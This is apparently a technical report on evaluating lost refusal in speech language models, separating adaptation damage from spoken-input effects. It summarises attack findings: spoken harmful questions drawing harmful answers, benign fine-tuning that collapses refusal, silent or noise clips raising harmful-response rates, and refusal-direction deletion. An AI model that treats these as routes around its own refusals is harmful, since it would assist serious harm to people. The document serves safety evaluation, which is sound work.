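# Separating safety lost in speech adaptation from the effects of spoken input

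## Why a score on spoken prompts cannot show where safety was lost

A speech language model writes replies to recorded speech. Many developers build one from a backbone, a text language model that already works as an assistant. They attach components that convert sound into a form the backbone can process, then train the combination on recordings. This training is called speech adaptation, and it produces the adapted model.

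Text assistants usually decline to help with serious harm, but their speech versions are often less likely to decline. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) put 350 harmful questions to four openly available speech models using text-to-speech (TTS) software, which reads text aloud in a synthetic voice. They asked each question five times. On average, the models gave at least one harmful answer to 69.14 percent of the questions.

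That number could have several causes. Speech adaptation may have damaged refusal in the backbone, so that typed requests succeed too. Or refusal may still work on typed text and fail only when the same words are spoken. The backbone may also have had little safety before adaptation. Two of the four models were built on Vicuna, a text model without safety training. The smaller Vicuna gave harmful answers to 68.19 percent of the questions when Yang and colleagues typed them, and the speech model built on it did so for 67.33 percent of the spoken versions.

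### The parts of a speech model

*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general description of the usual design, which has three parts. An audio encoder turns the sound wave, thousands of numbers per second, into a much shorter sequence of vectors. A projector (called a "modality adapter" in the survey) maps those vectors into the backbone's input space and often shortens the sequence further. The backbone then takes the result as input and generates a reply one token, or word fragment, at a time.

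Typed text skips the first two parts and reaches the same backbone through a lookup table, which supplies a vector for each token. A spoken prompt often comes with some typed text, such as the carrier instruction "answer the question in the audio", and the backbone receives both in one sequence.

Developers differ over which parts to train. According to Arora and colleagues, they usually leave the encoder fixed and train the projector from scratch, but *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), another survey, finds no agreement on whether to train the backbone. The SLAM recipe, described in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026), trains only the projector. According to *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026), developers more commonly train all three parts together, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for the backbone. LoRA trains a small set of added weights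 and leaves the original ones unchanged.

If the backbone stayed frozen during speech adaptation, a typed prompt in the same format passes through the same weights as before, so typed refusals cannot have changed. If training altered the backbone, they may have changed. *Granite-speech* (2025) describes a model whose LoRA weights adapt the backbone to speech but are not used when the prompt contains no audio. A typed test of such a system examines only the text model, and could find no loss of safety even if the LoRA weights make responses to spoken requests less safe.

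### Where refusals come from

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, usually opening with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Text models learn to refuse late in their development, when developers train them over several rounds to follow harmless instructions and decline harmful ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three models trained this way refused 96 to 100 percent of test prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of plainly harmful instructions.

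Refusal is more fragile than those rates suggest. Chat software wraps each user message in special markers. When Zhao and colleagues left out the markers that follow the message, Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96.0 to 58.9 percent, even though the wording of the instructions was unchanged. Speech changes the form of the input far more than a missing marker does, so we cannot assume that a model will still refuse when the prompt is spoken.

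Speech adaptation does not usually teach refusal from scratch. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that speech models inherit their refusals from text safety training and that no safety training on audio reinforces them. Inherited refusal can still work well. As released, the three models in their study gave harmful answers to between 0.19 and 7.69 percent of the AdvBench instructions read aloud. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, also finds that refusal of openly harmful requests carries over to speech with little loss. But its best-known example, a 92.1 percent refusal rate for Gemini-3-Pro on clean audio, is weak evidence about inheritance because Google has not published how it combined text and audio in training its Gemini models.

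*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Foo and Lee averaged a model's internal activations over harmful prompts and over benign ones, and took the difference as a direction associated with refusal. They then deleted this direction from the activations while the model processed harmful speech, and measured how strongly the model still tended to open its reply with a refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni, deletion at a middle layer of the backbone lowered this score from 6.85 to −0.25, while the corresponding deletion at the projector changed it by 0.013. Deleting a direction computed from typed prompts on the backbone alone had 99 percent as much effect on speech as deleting the direction computed from speech.

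So the refusal of spoken requests depends heavily on structure that existed before any audio training. The size of the effect is less certain because the harmful and benign prompts also differed in phrasing. When Foo and Lee used naturally worded benign prompts instead, the drop shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. Their score is also based only on the first token of the reply, and a reply that does not open with a refusal is not necessarily harmful.

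### Four causes of one missed refusal

In one example, the backbone refuses the typed question "How can someone manufacture illegal drugs?", but the adapted model answers the spoken version with a list of steps. Any of at least four faults would produce this result.

The first explanation is weakened refusal, meaning that speech adaptation changed the backbone's weights and the model no longer declines such requests in any form. If so, typing the question into the adapted model would also produce the list of steps. Yang and colleagues favour this explanation for part of what they saw in Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, and describe the backbone's safety as "diluted" by multimodal training.

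Mishearing is a second possibility. Suppose the model hears "illegal" as "legal" and explains how companies make medicines. A judge who compares the answer with the original question may well mark it harmful. A model that never writes out a transcript may still mishear words, because these models appear to form a transcript internally. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) reports that the word being spoken can be recovered from the middle layers of three models not trained in transcription. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives an example from a common-sense quiz in which "mountie" was misheard as "Amante". Without the clue to Canada, the model placed the scene in New York instead of Toronto.

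A model can also recognise every word and still respond wrongly. Billa compared the speech model Ultravox with a pipeline that first transcribes the audio and then passes the text to the same backbone. Of the news stories that both misclassified, 81 percent had been transcribed correctly. These were not safety tests, but a backbone can likewise have the words of a harmful request and not treat them as harmful. This failure, called unrecognised harm in this report, is plausible wherever the projector maps speech into a region that text safety training never covered. In Qwen-Audio, Yang and colleagues found that the activations for typed harmful and benign questions formed distinct clusters, while those for spoken questions were mixed together.

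Their plot fits a fourth explanation equally well, in which the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the user's instruction differ mainly by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the end of the whole prompt differ mainly by whether the model is about to refuse. At the earlier position, harmful instructions that a model accepted still clustered with the harmful ones it refused, so a model can recognise harm without refusing. The Qwen-Audio clusters came from the last position, so the mixing may reflect a failure to refuse rather than a failure to recognise harm.

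Roh and colleagues make the strongest case that speech models can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. They took finished speech models and trained them further on harmless spoken questions, updating only the backbone. In the worst case, the share of spoken AdvBench prompts that Kimi-Audio answered harmfully rose from 4.62 to 87.12 percent. In another model, Audio Flamingo 3, the activation along the refusal direction in a late layer fell from about 186 to about 8. They conclude that the model still detects the harm but has stopped refusing.

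The collapse of the refusal signal is well supported, but the claim about detection is less so. A frozen encoder guarantees that the same vectors reach the backbone, but the altered backbone may no longer class them as harmful. Because the evaluation used both of its harmful-prompt benchmarks in audio form, weakened refusal could also explain the jump to 87 percent. Separating these explanations would require scores on typed prompts for the same trained models.

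The four causes can overlap. A change in the weights that shows on typed prompts may have destroyed the model's recognition of harmful requests or only its refusal of them, and one model may mishear some requests and answer others that it recognizes as harmful. If 30 percent of spoken requests get a harmful answer, any one of the four causes or any mixture of them could be responsible, and the score does not show which.

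### Why the cause matters

Weakened refusal and the effects of spoken input need largely different repairs. To repair weakened refusal, developers need to change the speech adaptation. They can freeze the backbone, which *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) credits with preventing the loss of reasoning ability, or train the adapted model to imitate the backbone's outputs. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) found that such imitation reduced the loss of the original text behaviour. They measured general language prediction, so a similar benefit for refusal is likely but unproven.

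A model that mishears needs a better encoder or more varied recordings instead. Extra examples of refusal don't help if the request reaches the backbone as a question about medicines. For unrecognised harm, a promising repair is to make the model's internal representations of the spoken and typed versions of a sentence more similar, so that the existing text safety training applies to both.

Where the model recognises harm and answers anyway, a much cheaper repair may do. Roh and colleagues added a typed standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 65.58 percent to zero in one damaged version of Kimi-Audio and from 30.09 to 0.58 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni. (A model that refused everything would score just as well, so a developer would want to check harmless requests before relying on this.)

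A typed-only test can detect weakened refusal but will miss any fault that arises only with sound. A spoken-only test cannot separate the causes of a failure, and it can also miss weakened refusal, because a model that handles speech badly may produce few harmful answers even if it has little refusal left. Yang and colleagues attribute some low scores for the two SALMONN models, which are built on Vicuna, to the models' many irrelevant replies. In some *VoxSafeBench* tests, models did worse on typed inputs than on spoken ones because they wrote long unsafe answers to text but fell back on short refusals to audio.

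Two comparisons separate the main possibilities. An evaluator first gives the backbone and the adapted model the same typed prompts. No sound is involved, so a rise in harmful answers from the adapted model points to the training. This is the adaptation effect. The evaluator then gives the adapted model the same requests typed and spoken. Since the model is the same, a rise in harmful answers to the spoken requests points to the form of the input. This is the speech-input effect. Cuervo and colleagues divide the loss of general ability in the same way, into "forgetting" and "cross-modal misalignment". They found that forgetting was the better predictor of text scores and misalignment of speech scores.

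The speech-input effect still combines cases where the model misheard the request, did not recognise it as harmful, or recognised the harm but did not refuse. Separating these cases requires further tests of what the model heard and of its internal activations.

### Two meanings of "ASR"

Speech researchers use "ASR" to mean automatic speech recognition, the conversion of audio into a transcript, while safety researchers use it to mean attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Yang and colleagues use it in the second sense, and Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use it in both in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*. The terms "speech recogniser" and "harmful-response rate" avoid the confusion.

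The harmful-response rate also cannot be calculated from the refusal rate, because a model can reply harmlessly without refusing. Aloufi and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal refused about 50 percent of the unsafe requests it understood and answered about 10 percent harmfully. Most of the remaining 40 percent got a harmless reply that was not a refusal.

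## Choosing the original model and testing both models on typed prompts

The adaptation effect describes speech adaptation only under two conditions that are easy to miss: the backbone's score comes from the model that speech training started from, and the two typed runs differ only in the model's weights.

### Finding the backbone

Developers release text models in families of checkpoints (saved sets of weights) with very similar names. A base model has mainly learned to continue text. A chat model is a base model that the developer has trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. Each family may also have several sizes and numbered releases. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the text model underlying its speech model as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a name that gives the family, release, size and chat status. In other cases, the exact checkpoint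 takes more work to identify.

Researchers have compared Qwen2-Audio, which Alibaba released in 2024, with different text models, for example. Yang and colleagues used Qwen-7B-Chat. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending speech models against attacks, lists Qwen2-Audio's language model as "Qwen2LM". Neither name matches the developers' account.

Chu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen-Audio*, report that they initialised the earlier model's language model with pre-trained weights from Qwen-7B. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, use "Qwen" for the base models and "Qwen-Chat" for the versions they trained further, adding examples dealing with violence, bias and pornography during that further training. Qwen-Audio and Qwen-7B-Chat therefore descend separately from Qwen-7B, and the safety training took place on the Qwen-7B-Chat branch.

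Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* that the newer model "still incorporates" Qwen-7B, and they cite the same 2023 report. In a blog post, Qwen, the Alibaba team behind both models, describes the starting point as "the Qwen language model". This wording is less specific and could refer to a chat version, but it most naturally means the base model.

"Qwen2LM" could mean at least three things. It could be a model from the Qwen2 family, a separate release with its own safety training: according to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), its developers used more than 500,000 instruction examples, some of them about safety, and then trained the model on preferences between answers. It could be a model from the 2023 Qwen family, which Djanibekov and colleagues cite in their text. Or it could be Qwen2-Audio itself with typed input, since they describe their baseline test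 as giving transcripts and clean speech to the speech models. In that last case their table contains no backbone at all. (The table also gives the Llama backbone as 3B in one column and 8B in another.)

When the documents are this vague, comparing weights may help identify the original model. An evaluator can subtract each candidate's weights from the adapted model's, layer by layer, and see which candidate is closest. If the backbone was frozen, its weights should match the original's exactly. After a short round of training they won't match exactly, but the true starting point should still be closer than a sibling that was trained differently. This only works if the candidates have the same architecture, and long training could make the result unclear.

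### What the wrong backbone does to the result

Suppose the harmful-response rate on typed prompts is *A* for the adapted model, *B* for its true backbone, and *C* for the model used in place of the backbone. The evaluator reports *A* − *C*, which equals (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*). Here *A* − *B* is the adaptation effect, and *B* − *C* is an error unrelated to speech that can be larger than the effect.

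In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio answered 6.59 percent of typed attempts harmfully and Qwen-7B-Chat 2.17 percent, an apparent safety loss of 4.42 points. Yang and colleagues did not test the base model, Qwen-7B, so their results don't show whether the training that produced Qwen2-Audio made it more or less safe on typed prompts. If Qwen-7B would have scored 20 percent, the training reduced harmful answers by 13.41 points. If it would have scored 1 percent, perhaps because it rambled instead of answering, the training increased them by 5.59 points.

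This undercuts their explanation that multimodal training diluted the backbone's safety. If the developers' account is right, Qwen2-Audio never had Qwen-7B-Chat's safety training, so it could not have lost it. The comparison still shows whether someone who picks the speech model over the chat model of the same family gets weaker refusals on typed requests, but it doesn't show that speech adaptation caused the difference.

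Replacing Qwen-7B-Chat with Qwen-7B would fix the arithmetic but leave a harder problem, because one stage of Qwen-Audio's training taught the base model both to hold a conversation and to respond to audio. Chu and colleagues first froze the language model and trained only the audio encoder. They then froze the encoder and trained the language model on 20,000 instruction examples, some with audio and some with text alone. Qwen2-Audio also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers that human annotators marked as good over those they marked as bad. Its refusals may have come from instruction training, from preference optimisation, or from the instruction data that Bai and colleagues mixed into Qwen's original pretraining.

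Subtracting the base model's rate would give the combined effect of learning to chat and learning to accept sound. To isolate the effect of learning to accept sound, a developer could train a copy of the backbone on the text-only examples and use that copy as the baseline. The same control works whenever the adapted model has had extra text training that its backbone has not. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they are usually better off choosing a different speech model whose backbone is a documented chat model.

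*Speech-IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well speech models follow instructions, runs into the same difficulty. Its "forgetting rate" is the relative change in instruction-following between a text backbone and the speech model built from it. Lu and colleagues list a forgetting rate of −50.20 percent for the older speech model SALMONN, but no rate for Qwen-Audio or Qwen2-Audio. The paper attributes such gaps to some models learning to follow instructions only during speech-text training, which leaves no earlier ability to measure.

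### When the backbone never refused much

The correct backbone can still be useless as a baseline if it rarely refuses harmful requests. SALMONN's backbone, Vicuna, had no safety training, so speech adaptation had very little refusal behavior to damage. A small adaptation effect in such a model is not evidence that its training method preserves safety.

A negative effect is even easier to misread. The smaller SALMONN gave harmful answers to plain typed questions in 24.00 percent of attempts, compared with 39.96 percent for Vicuna. Yang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant replies, and two other findings support this explanation. One is the forgetting rate above, since a model that has lost half its ability to follow instructions will often fail to follow harmful ones. The other is their count of the opening words of replies to spoken questions. Qwen2-Audio's safe replies mostly began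 with an explicit refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and its harmful ones with steps or a restatement of the question. SALMONN's safe and harmful replies began much like each other, as if the model tried to answer everything and sometimes failed.

It therefore makes sense to screen the backbone first. Foo and Lee screened their speech models in a similar way, requiring each to refuse at least 70 percent of harmful prompts and answer at least 80 percent of benign ones. They dropped one model, LLaMA-Omni, before the main analysis because it refused almost nothing. Their thresholds applied to spoken prompts, and the exact numbers are a matter of judgement. But an evaluator cannot learn much about lost refusal from a backbone that fails a comparable typed test, whatever the subtraction gives.

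### Keeping everything else the same

After identifying the correct original model, the evaluator has to make the two typed runs identical except for the weights. Mismatches arise because each model usually comes with its own software and default settings.

The special markers around a user's message make up the chat template. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues showed that leaving some of them out can weaken refusal with no change to the weights. This mistake is easy to make with speech models because their developers often extend the template. For instance, Qwen-Audio's training data has a label such as "Audio 1:" before each clip. The safest check is to print the exact sequence of tokens that reaches each model and compare the two sequences. If speech adaptation taught the model a new template, neither format is fair to both models, so the evaluator should run both models in both formats.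 A loss of safety that appears in only one format may be a formatting problem.

System prompts, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, can also have a large effect. Few evaluators would give only one of the two models an explicit instruction to refuse, like the one Roh and colleagues used as a repair, but milder differences are common. Lu and colleagues tell DeSTA2.5-Audio by default to focus on the audio clips and the instruction, and on a benchmark of spoken requests they tell it to act as a voice assistant. If an evaluator kept either prompt for the adapted model and gave the backbone none, any effect of the prompt would look like an effect of the changed weights.

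Decoding is the process of choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. Lu and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Yang and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1.0, which picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and ask each question five times. If a model refuses a request 95 percent of the time under sampling, greedy decoding will probably produce a refusal on every run. Sampling produces a harmful answer in up to 5 percent of attempts, so the chance of at least one in five independent attempts is up to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. An evaluator who used greedy decoding for the backbone and five samples per question for the adapted model could therefore measure a 23-point loss of safety even if the two models had identical weights.

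Greedy decoding can also hide a loss of safety. If training lowers the probability of refusal from 99 to 60 percent, the most likely reply may still be a refusal. Sampling both models with the same settings and number of attempts is the better default for the main comparison.

The wording of the prompt needs the same care. Yang and colleagues typed their questions in two ways, once plainly and once inside a frame that presented the question as the content of an audio clip and asked for detailed steps. The frame raised Qwen-7B-Chat's harmful answers from 2.17 to 7.09 percent of attempts. This increase of nearly five points, without any retraining, is slightly larger than the apparent loss in Qwen2-Audio on the plain questions. Yang and colleagues gave each wording to both models, so they could compare the models on the same prompts. Taking the backbone's score from one paper and the adapted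 model's from another would probably mix the effect of wording with the effect of adaptation.

Borrowed scores are also likely to come from different judges, the people or programs that decide whether a reply is harmful. A stricter judge for the adapted model can make it seem that adaptation reduced safety when it didn't. Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an automated safety classifier, for every reply. The judge should also see the same version of the request each time, because a reply that looks harmless on its own may look harmful next to the request.

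### A check with a frozen backbone

Before relying on this matching, evaluators can check whether it has worked by testing a speech model with a frozen backbone. Lu and colleagues froze both the language model and the audio model in DeSTA2.5-Audio and trained only the part that connects them, about 131 million of 8.8 billion parameters. The true adaptation effect is therefore zero for typed prompts with no clip, and any difference the evaluator measures between the two models comes from the test setup.

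The check goes like this:

1. Confirm that the language-model weights in the two downloads are identical.
2. Send a few dozen typed prompts to both models, without audio, and compare the token sequences that go in.
3. Compare the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These should agree up to small rounding differences.
4. Decode greedily and compare the replies, which should match almost word for word.
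5. Run the full set of harmful prompts with the planned sampling settings. The two harmful-response rates should then differ only by chance.

A gap at the third step usually comes from a different template, system prompt or numerical precision. If there is no gap at the fourth step but one appears at the last, the cause is probably the sampling settings or the judge. Granite-speech can serve the same purpose, since its added weights are inactive when a prompt contains no audio.

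The published scores for DeSTA2.5-Audio come close to this check, but the adapted model received speech instead of typed prompts. Lu and colleagues used the AdvBench portion of VoiceBench, a benchmark that uses TTS to read existing text tests aloud. They report a safety score of 98.27 for DeSTA2.5-Audio and 98.08 for its backbone, which received transcripts of the same clips. The gap of 0.19 points amounts to one prompt if they used all 520 AdvBench instructions. The adapted model's score also depends on how well it handles sound, although a speech recogniser helps by supplying a transcript to the language model alongside the audio vectors. One would expect such close scores if the weights were intact and the transcript was good, whereas a typed run would test the weights alone.

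Instruction-following scores can differ slightly even when the language model's weights are unchanged. DeSTA2.5-Audio, which left its language model unchanged, scored 93.89 on *Speech-IFEval*, while the reference system for its backbone scored 93.52, a forgetting rate of +0.40 percent. That small gain must come from the input, the prompts or chance. Differences of a similar size in a model with trained weights would deserve little attention.

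The check catches errors in the shared part of the setup, including the sampling code and the judge. A second speech model may have a different template or default settings, so the evaluator has to compare its token sequences again, even after the check has passed.

### Typed prompts with and without an empty clip

A typed prompt for a speech model can be text alone or text with an audio clip that contains no words. Some software requires a clip, and some evaluators add one so that typed and spoken prompts have the same layout.

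The language model receives vectors even for a silent clip. In Qwen-Audio, each encoder vector covers about 40 milliseconds of sound, so two seconds of silence add roughly 50 vectors to the prompt and fourteen seconds add roughly 350. In a model like Granite-speech, a silent clip would presumably also activate the weights that a text-only prompt leaves inactive.

To test how much this matters, Yang and colleagues typed the 350 harmful questions into four openly available models (Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and the two versions of SALMONN) and attached one of three kinds of wordless clip: silence, random noise with the same mean and variance as their recordings of spoken questions, or random noise from a standard normal distribution. The last kind is far louder than speech, since about a third of its values fall outside the range of −1 to 1 that digital audio normally stays within. The clips lasted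 from 2 to 14 seconds, in two-second steps. For comparison, they also ran the questions with no clip.

With a wordless clip added, the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer from Qwen-Audio differed from the no-clip result by up to 32.58 points. Yang and colleagues do not state whether it rose or fell. If the figure is in percentage points, as it appears to be, the largest change must have been a rise, to about 52 percent, because the no-clip share was only 19.71 percent. Without a clip, Qwen-Audio and Qwen-7B-Chat differed by less than 12 points on the same measure, so the choice of a wordless clip could matter almost three times as much as the choice between those two models.

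The other models reacted differently. Noise affected all four. Silence clearly affected the two Qwen models but only slightly affected SALMONN, which gave harmful answers gradually more often as the clip approached ten seconds. Yang and colleagues suggest that wordless audio moves the model's internal activations to a region where its safety training is unreliable. In their plots, longer silences shifted SALMONN's activations gradually in one direction, whereas the Qwen activations shifted abruptly. The plots are consistent with that explanation but do not show whether the shifts caused the harmful answers.

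The baseline for measuring the adaptation effect should be text with no audio. A text backbone cannot accept a clip, so this is the only form of the prompt that both models can receive identically, and the frozen-backbone check depends on it. Typed text with a silent clip is still a useful extra test of the adapted model, because it shows how the model reacts to audio when there are no words to mishear. If the software requires a clip, the evaluator should try silence at several lengths and report the range of results, since none of them is neutral.

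The choice also affects the speech-input effect, which is measured from the same typed score. Suppose an empty clip raises the adapted model's typed rate by 10 points. The adaptation effect will then be 10 points too high and the speech-input effect 10 points too low, because the model's reaction to audio is counted as damage to its weights.

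## Adding spoken prompts and dividing the safety loss

Once the two typed runs match, the evaluator also needs to run the adapted model on recordings of the same requests. The harmful-response rates from these three runs are enough to divide the total loss of safety between the change of model and the change from text to speech.

### The two formulas

Let *H*(model, input) stand for a model's harmful-response rate on one form of the prompts. The two effects are then:

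adaptation effect = *H*(adapted, typed) − *H*(backbone, typed)

speech-input effect = *H*(adapted, spoken) − *H*(adapted, typed)

When we add them, *H*(adapted, typed) cancels out:

adaptation effect + speech-input effect = *H*(adapted, spoken) − *H*(backbone, typed)

The adaptation effect and the speech-input effect add up to the total safety loss between typing a request to the original backbone and speaking it to the adapted model. Suppose the backbone answers 5 percent of typed requests harmfully, while the adapted model does so for 12 percent of the same typed requests and 30 percent of the spoken versions. The total loss is 25 percentage points, of which 7 are the adaptation effect and 18 are the speech-input effect.

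This sum holds for any three numbers, even badly measured ones, so it is not evidence that the experiment was sound. It does show which results an error would change. Choosing the wrong backbone changes the adaptation effect and the total by the same amount, but does not change the speech-input effect. An error in the adapted model's typed score shifts points from one effect to the other without changing the total. A poor recording changes the speech-input effect and the total.

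The adapted model's typed score must also be the same number in both formulas, and filtering the prompts can easily make it differ. Aloufi and colleagues gave speech models typed and spoken versions of 1,400 unsafe prompts, 100 from each of 14 categories, and scored safety only where the model had understood the request. That suits their question, which concerns the speech model alone. But if an evaluator drops misheard requests when calculating the speech-input effect and keeps them when calculating the adaptation effect, the two effects are measured on different sets of requests and no longer add up to a single total. Any filter should remove the same requests from every run.

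Either effect can be negative. *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on audio models, compares typed and spoken attacks on 12 models. Harmful answers were usually more common with spoken attacks, but SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave significantly more of them to typed attacks, perhaps only because these two models handle speech poorly.

Both effects are also net figures. A speech-input effect of 4 points on 350 questions is a net change of 14 questions. Speech might have turned 14 safe replies harmful, or it might have turned 64 safe replies harmful and 50 harmful replies safe. A model in the second case is far more sensitive to speech, but the subtraction gives 4 points in both cases, so it's worth keeping the result for each request as well as the averages.

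### The same subtraction on accuracy scores

The closest published parallel concerns general ability. Cuervo and colleagues tested speech models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding. They list how far each model's accuracy falls short of its text backbone's, once with spoken questions and once with typed ones. Subtracting the typed shortfall from the spoken one gives the speech-input effect on accuracy:

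| Model | Total loss of accuracy | Loss already present on typed questions | Further loss on spoken questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| DiVA | 26.1 | 3.0 | 23.1 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 20.1 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

(The last column is calculated from their averages, in percentage points.) Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice have similar total losses, but only Qwen2-Audio does almost as well as its backbone on typed questions. A developer trying to repair GLM-4-Voice would therefore want to look first at how the training changed the text model.

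A small total can also be the sum of two larger changes in opposite directions. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, GLM-4-Voice lost only 1.9 points overall. It scored 3.4 points higher than its backbone on typed prompts, but switching to speech lowered its score by 5.3 points. Reporting the effects in points is therefore safer than reporting them as shares of the total, which mean little when the effects have opposite signs.

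The two sets of shortfalls can be used to check the tables. Adding the shortfall to the speech model's accuracy gives the backbone's score, which should be the same for spoken and typed results. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the MMSU test, the spoken results imply a backbone score of 51.2 and the typed results 70.8. The spoken shortfall, listed as −9.8, is almost certainly a misprint for +9.8. Changing the sign makes the two scores match and reproduces the published average of 5.0.

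DiVA lost 3 points on typed questions, even though its developers reported freezing the backbone, which should have prevented any loss. Cuervo and colleagues found that the released model's weights differ from those of Llama-3.1-8B, the model it appears to be built on, and they attribute the loss to this difference. A nonzero adaptation effect in a supposedly frozen model is therefore a reason to compare the weights again.

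Preserving a model's performance on typed prompts also doesn't guarantee that it will perform as well on spoken ones. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Freeze-Omni, another model with a frozen backbone, loses no ability on text but performs much worse on speech, so its adaptation effect is zero and its speech-input effect is large. These results all measure ability, and a loss in refusal may not divide between the two effects in the same way.

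### Two extra tests with typed transcripts

The speech-input effect includes everything that changes when a request is spoken instead of typed. An evaluator can narrow it down by running each clip through a speech recogniser and giving both models the transcript as text. This adds two rates, *H*(adapted, transcript) and *H*(backbone, transcript).

The adapted model's score on transcripts splits the speech-input effect in two:

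effect of changed wording = *H*(adapted, transcript) − *H*(adapted, typed)

effect of receiving audio = *H*(adapted, spoken) − *H*(adapted, transcript)

Changed wording covers misrecognised words, lost punctuation, spelled-out numbers and any other differences between the original text and the transcript. The remainder is the effect of giving the model audio instead of roughly the same words as text.

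The backbone's score on transcripts shows how the changed wording affects a model that never went through speech adaptation. It also represents a real alternative to the speech model, a cascade, which transcribes speech and passes the text to an ordinary language model. The difference *H*(adapted, spoken) − *H*(backbone, transcript) is the safety lost by using the speech model instead of a cascade with the same backbone.

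To continue the invented example, suppose the backbone answers 4 percent of the transcripts harmfully and the adapted model 11 percent:

| | Typed original | Typed transcript | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 5 | 4 | – |
| Adapted model | 12 | 11 | 30 |

The transcript errors lower both models' rates by a point, presumably because a few requests no longer make sense. The adaptation effect is 7 points on either kind of text. Receiving audio adds 19 points, so recognition errors like those in the transcripts do not explain the loss. If the adapted model had scored 28 percent on the transcripts, almost all of the speech-input effect would have come from the wording, and a user could have produced the same effect by typing.

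Wording errors can raise or lower the rate. Writing "legal" for "illegal" lowers it, but garbling the name of a dangerous substance might raise it if the model no longer refuses and can still infer what the user meant.

On clean recordings, the wording effect will often be small. Cuervo and colleagues tested a cascade of the recogniser Whisper-Large-v3 and the text model Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy was on average 2.2 points lower than that of the same text model given the original questions. The loss ranged from zero on PIQA to 5.0 points on OpenBookQA, a science test. When Billa replaced a large version of Whisper with a small one, the cascade gave nearly the same answers. Agreement was between 0.93 and 0.98 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

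Averages like these can hide errors in single words that change the meaning of a sentence. When Ultravox and its cascade both misjudged whether a film review was positive, the transcript was faulty in 66 percent of cases, compared with about 19 percent when both misclassified a news topic. Billa's explanation is that losing a single negation can reverse the meaning of a review. Losing one word can probably change the meaning of a harmful request too.

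#### The text model must be the true backbone

The cascade is useful for this purpose only if it contains the adapted model's own backbone. Billa compared Ultravox's answers on a common-sense quiz with those of two cascades. Agreement was 0.65 when the cascade used Qwen2.5-7B and 0.78 when it used Llama-3.1-8B, which is Ultravox's backbone. Someone who had tried only the Qwen cascade would have blamed the audio for differences that came from the text model.

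Billa's results for Qwen2-Audio are harder to interpret because both cascades may have used the wrong language model. Qwen2-Audio's developers name the older Qwen-7B as its starting point, but the cascades used Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2-7B. Switching from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2-7B, the supposed match, reduced agreement on film reviews from 0.62 to 0.54. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio handles sentiment differently from a cascade, but if neither cascade contained the right model, the drop is weak evidence of how Qwen2-Audio processes sound.

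*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) has a similar problem. It tests whether Qwen2-Audio declines to answer when a recording doesn't contain the information needed, and compares it with a cascade of Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper calls the cascade "an instrument, not a competitor" and concludes that if the cascade correctly abstains where Qwen2-Audio does not, the fault arises after Qwen2-Audio has perceived the speech. That would follow if both systems used the same text model, but the cascade's is newer and may be better at abstaining whatever the form of the input.

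Even with the right backbone, a transcript only records the words the recogniser produced, and the adapted model may have recognised different ones. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speech, a Whisper cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percent in accuracy on the tasks where a transcript should be enough, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 percent on film reviews and common-sense questions. So the transcript can be good even when the speech model has misrecognised the clip, and the effect of receiving audio will then include the model's recognition errors. To separate those errors from the other effects of audio, the evaluator has to test which words the adapted model itself recognised.

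### Dividing a published drop of 45 points

Yang and colleagues published all three rates needed for the basic division, although they did not use transcripts. They report an average safety drop of 45.15 percent for Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio compared with their backbone on the text version of the same questions.

The figure comes from their experiment, which used Google's TTS system to read aloud 350 harmful questions across seven categories of harm. The published rates are averages over three complete runs. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are more useful as an example of the arithmetic than as a guide to how safe speech models are today.

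The spoken prompts in the main experiment came with a typed carrier instruction, "Please generate detailed steps for the question in the audio." The matching typed prompts are the framed questions, which ended with the same instruction. These are the percentages of questions that drew at least one harmful answer in five attempts:

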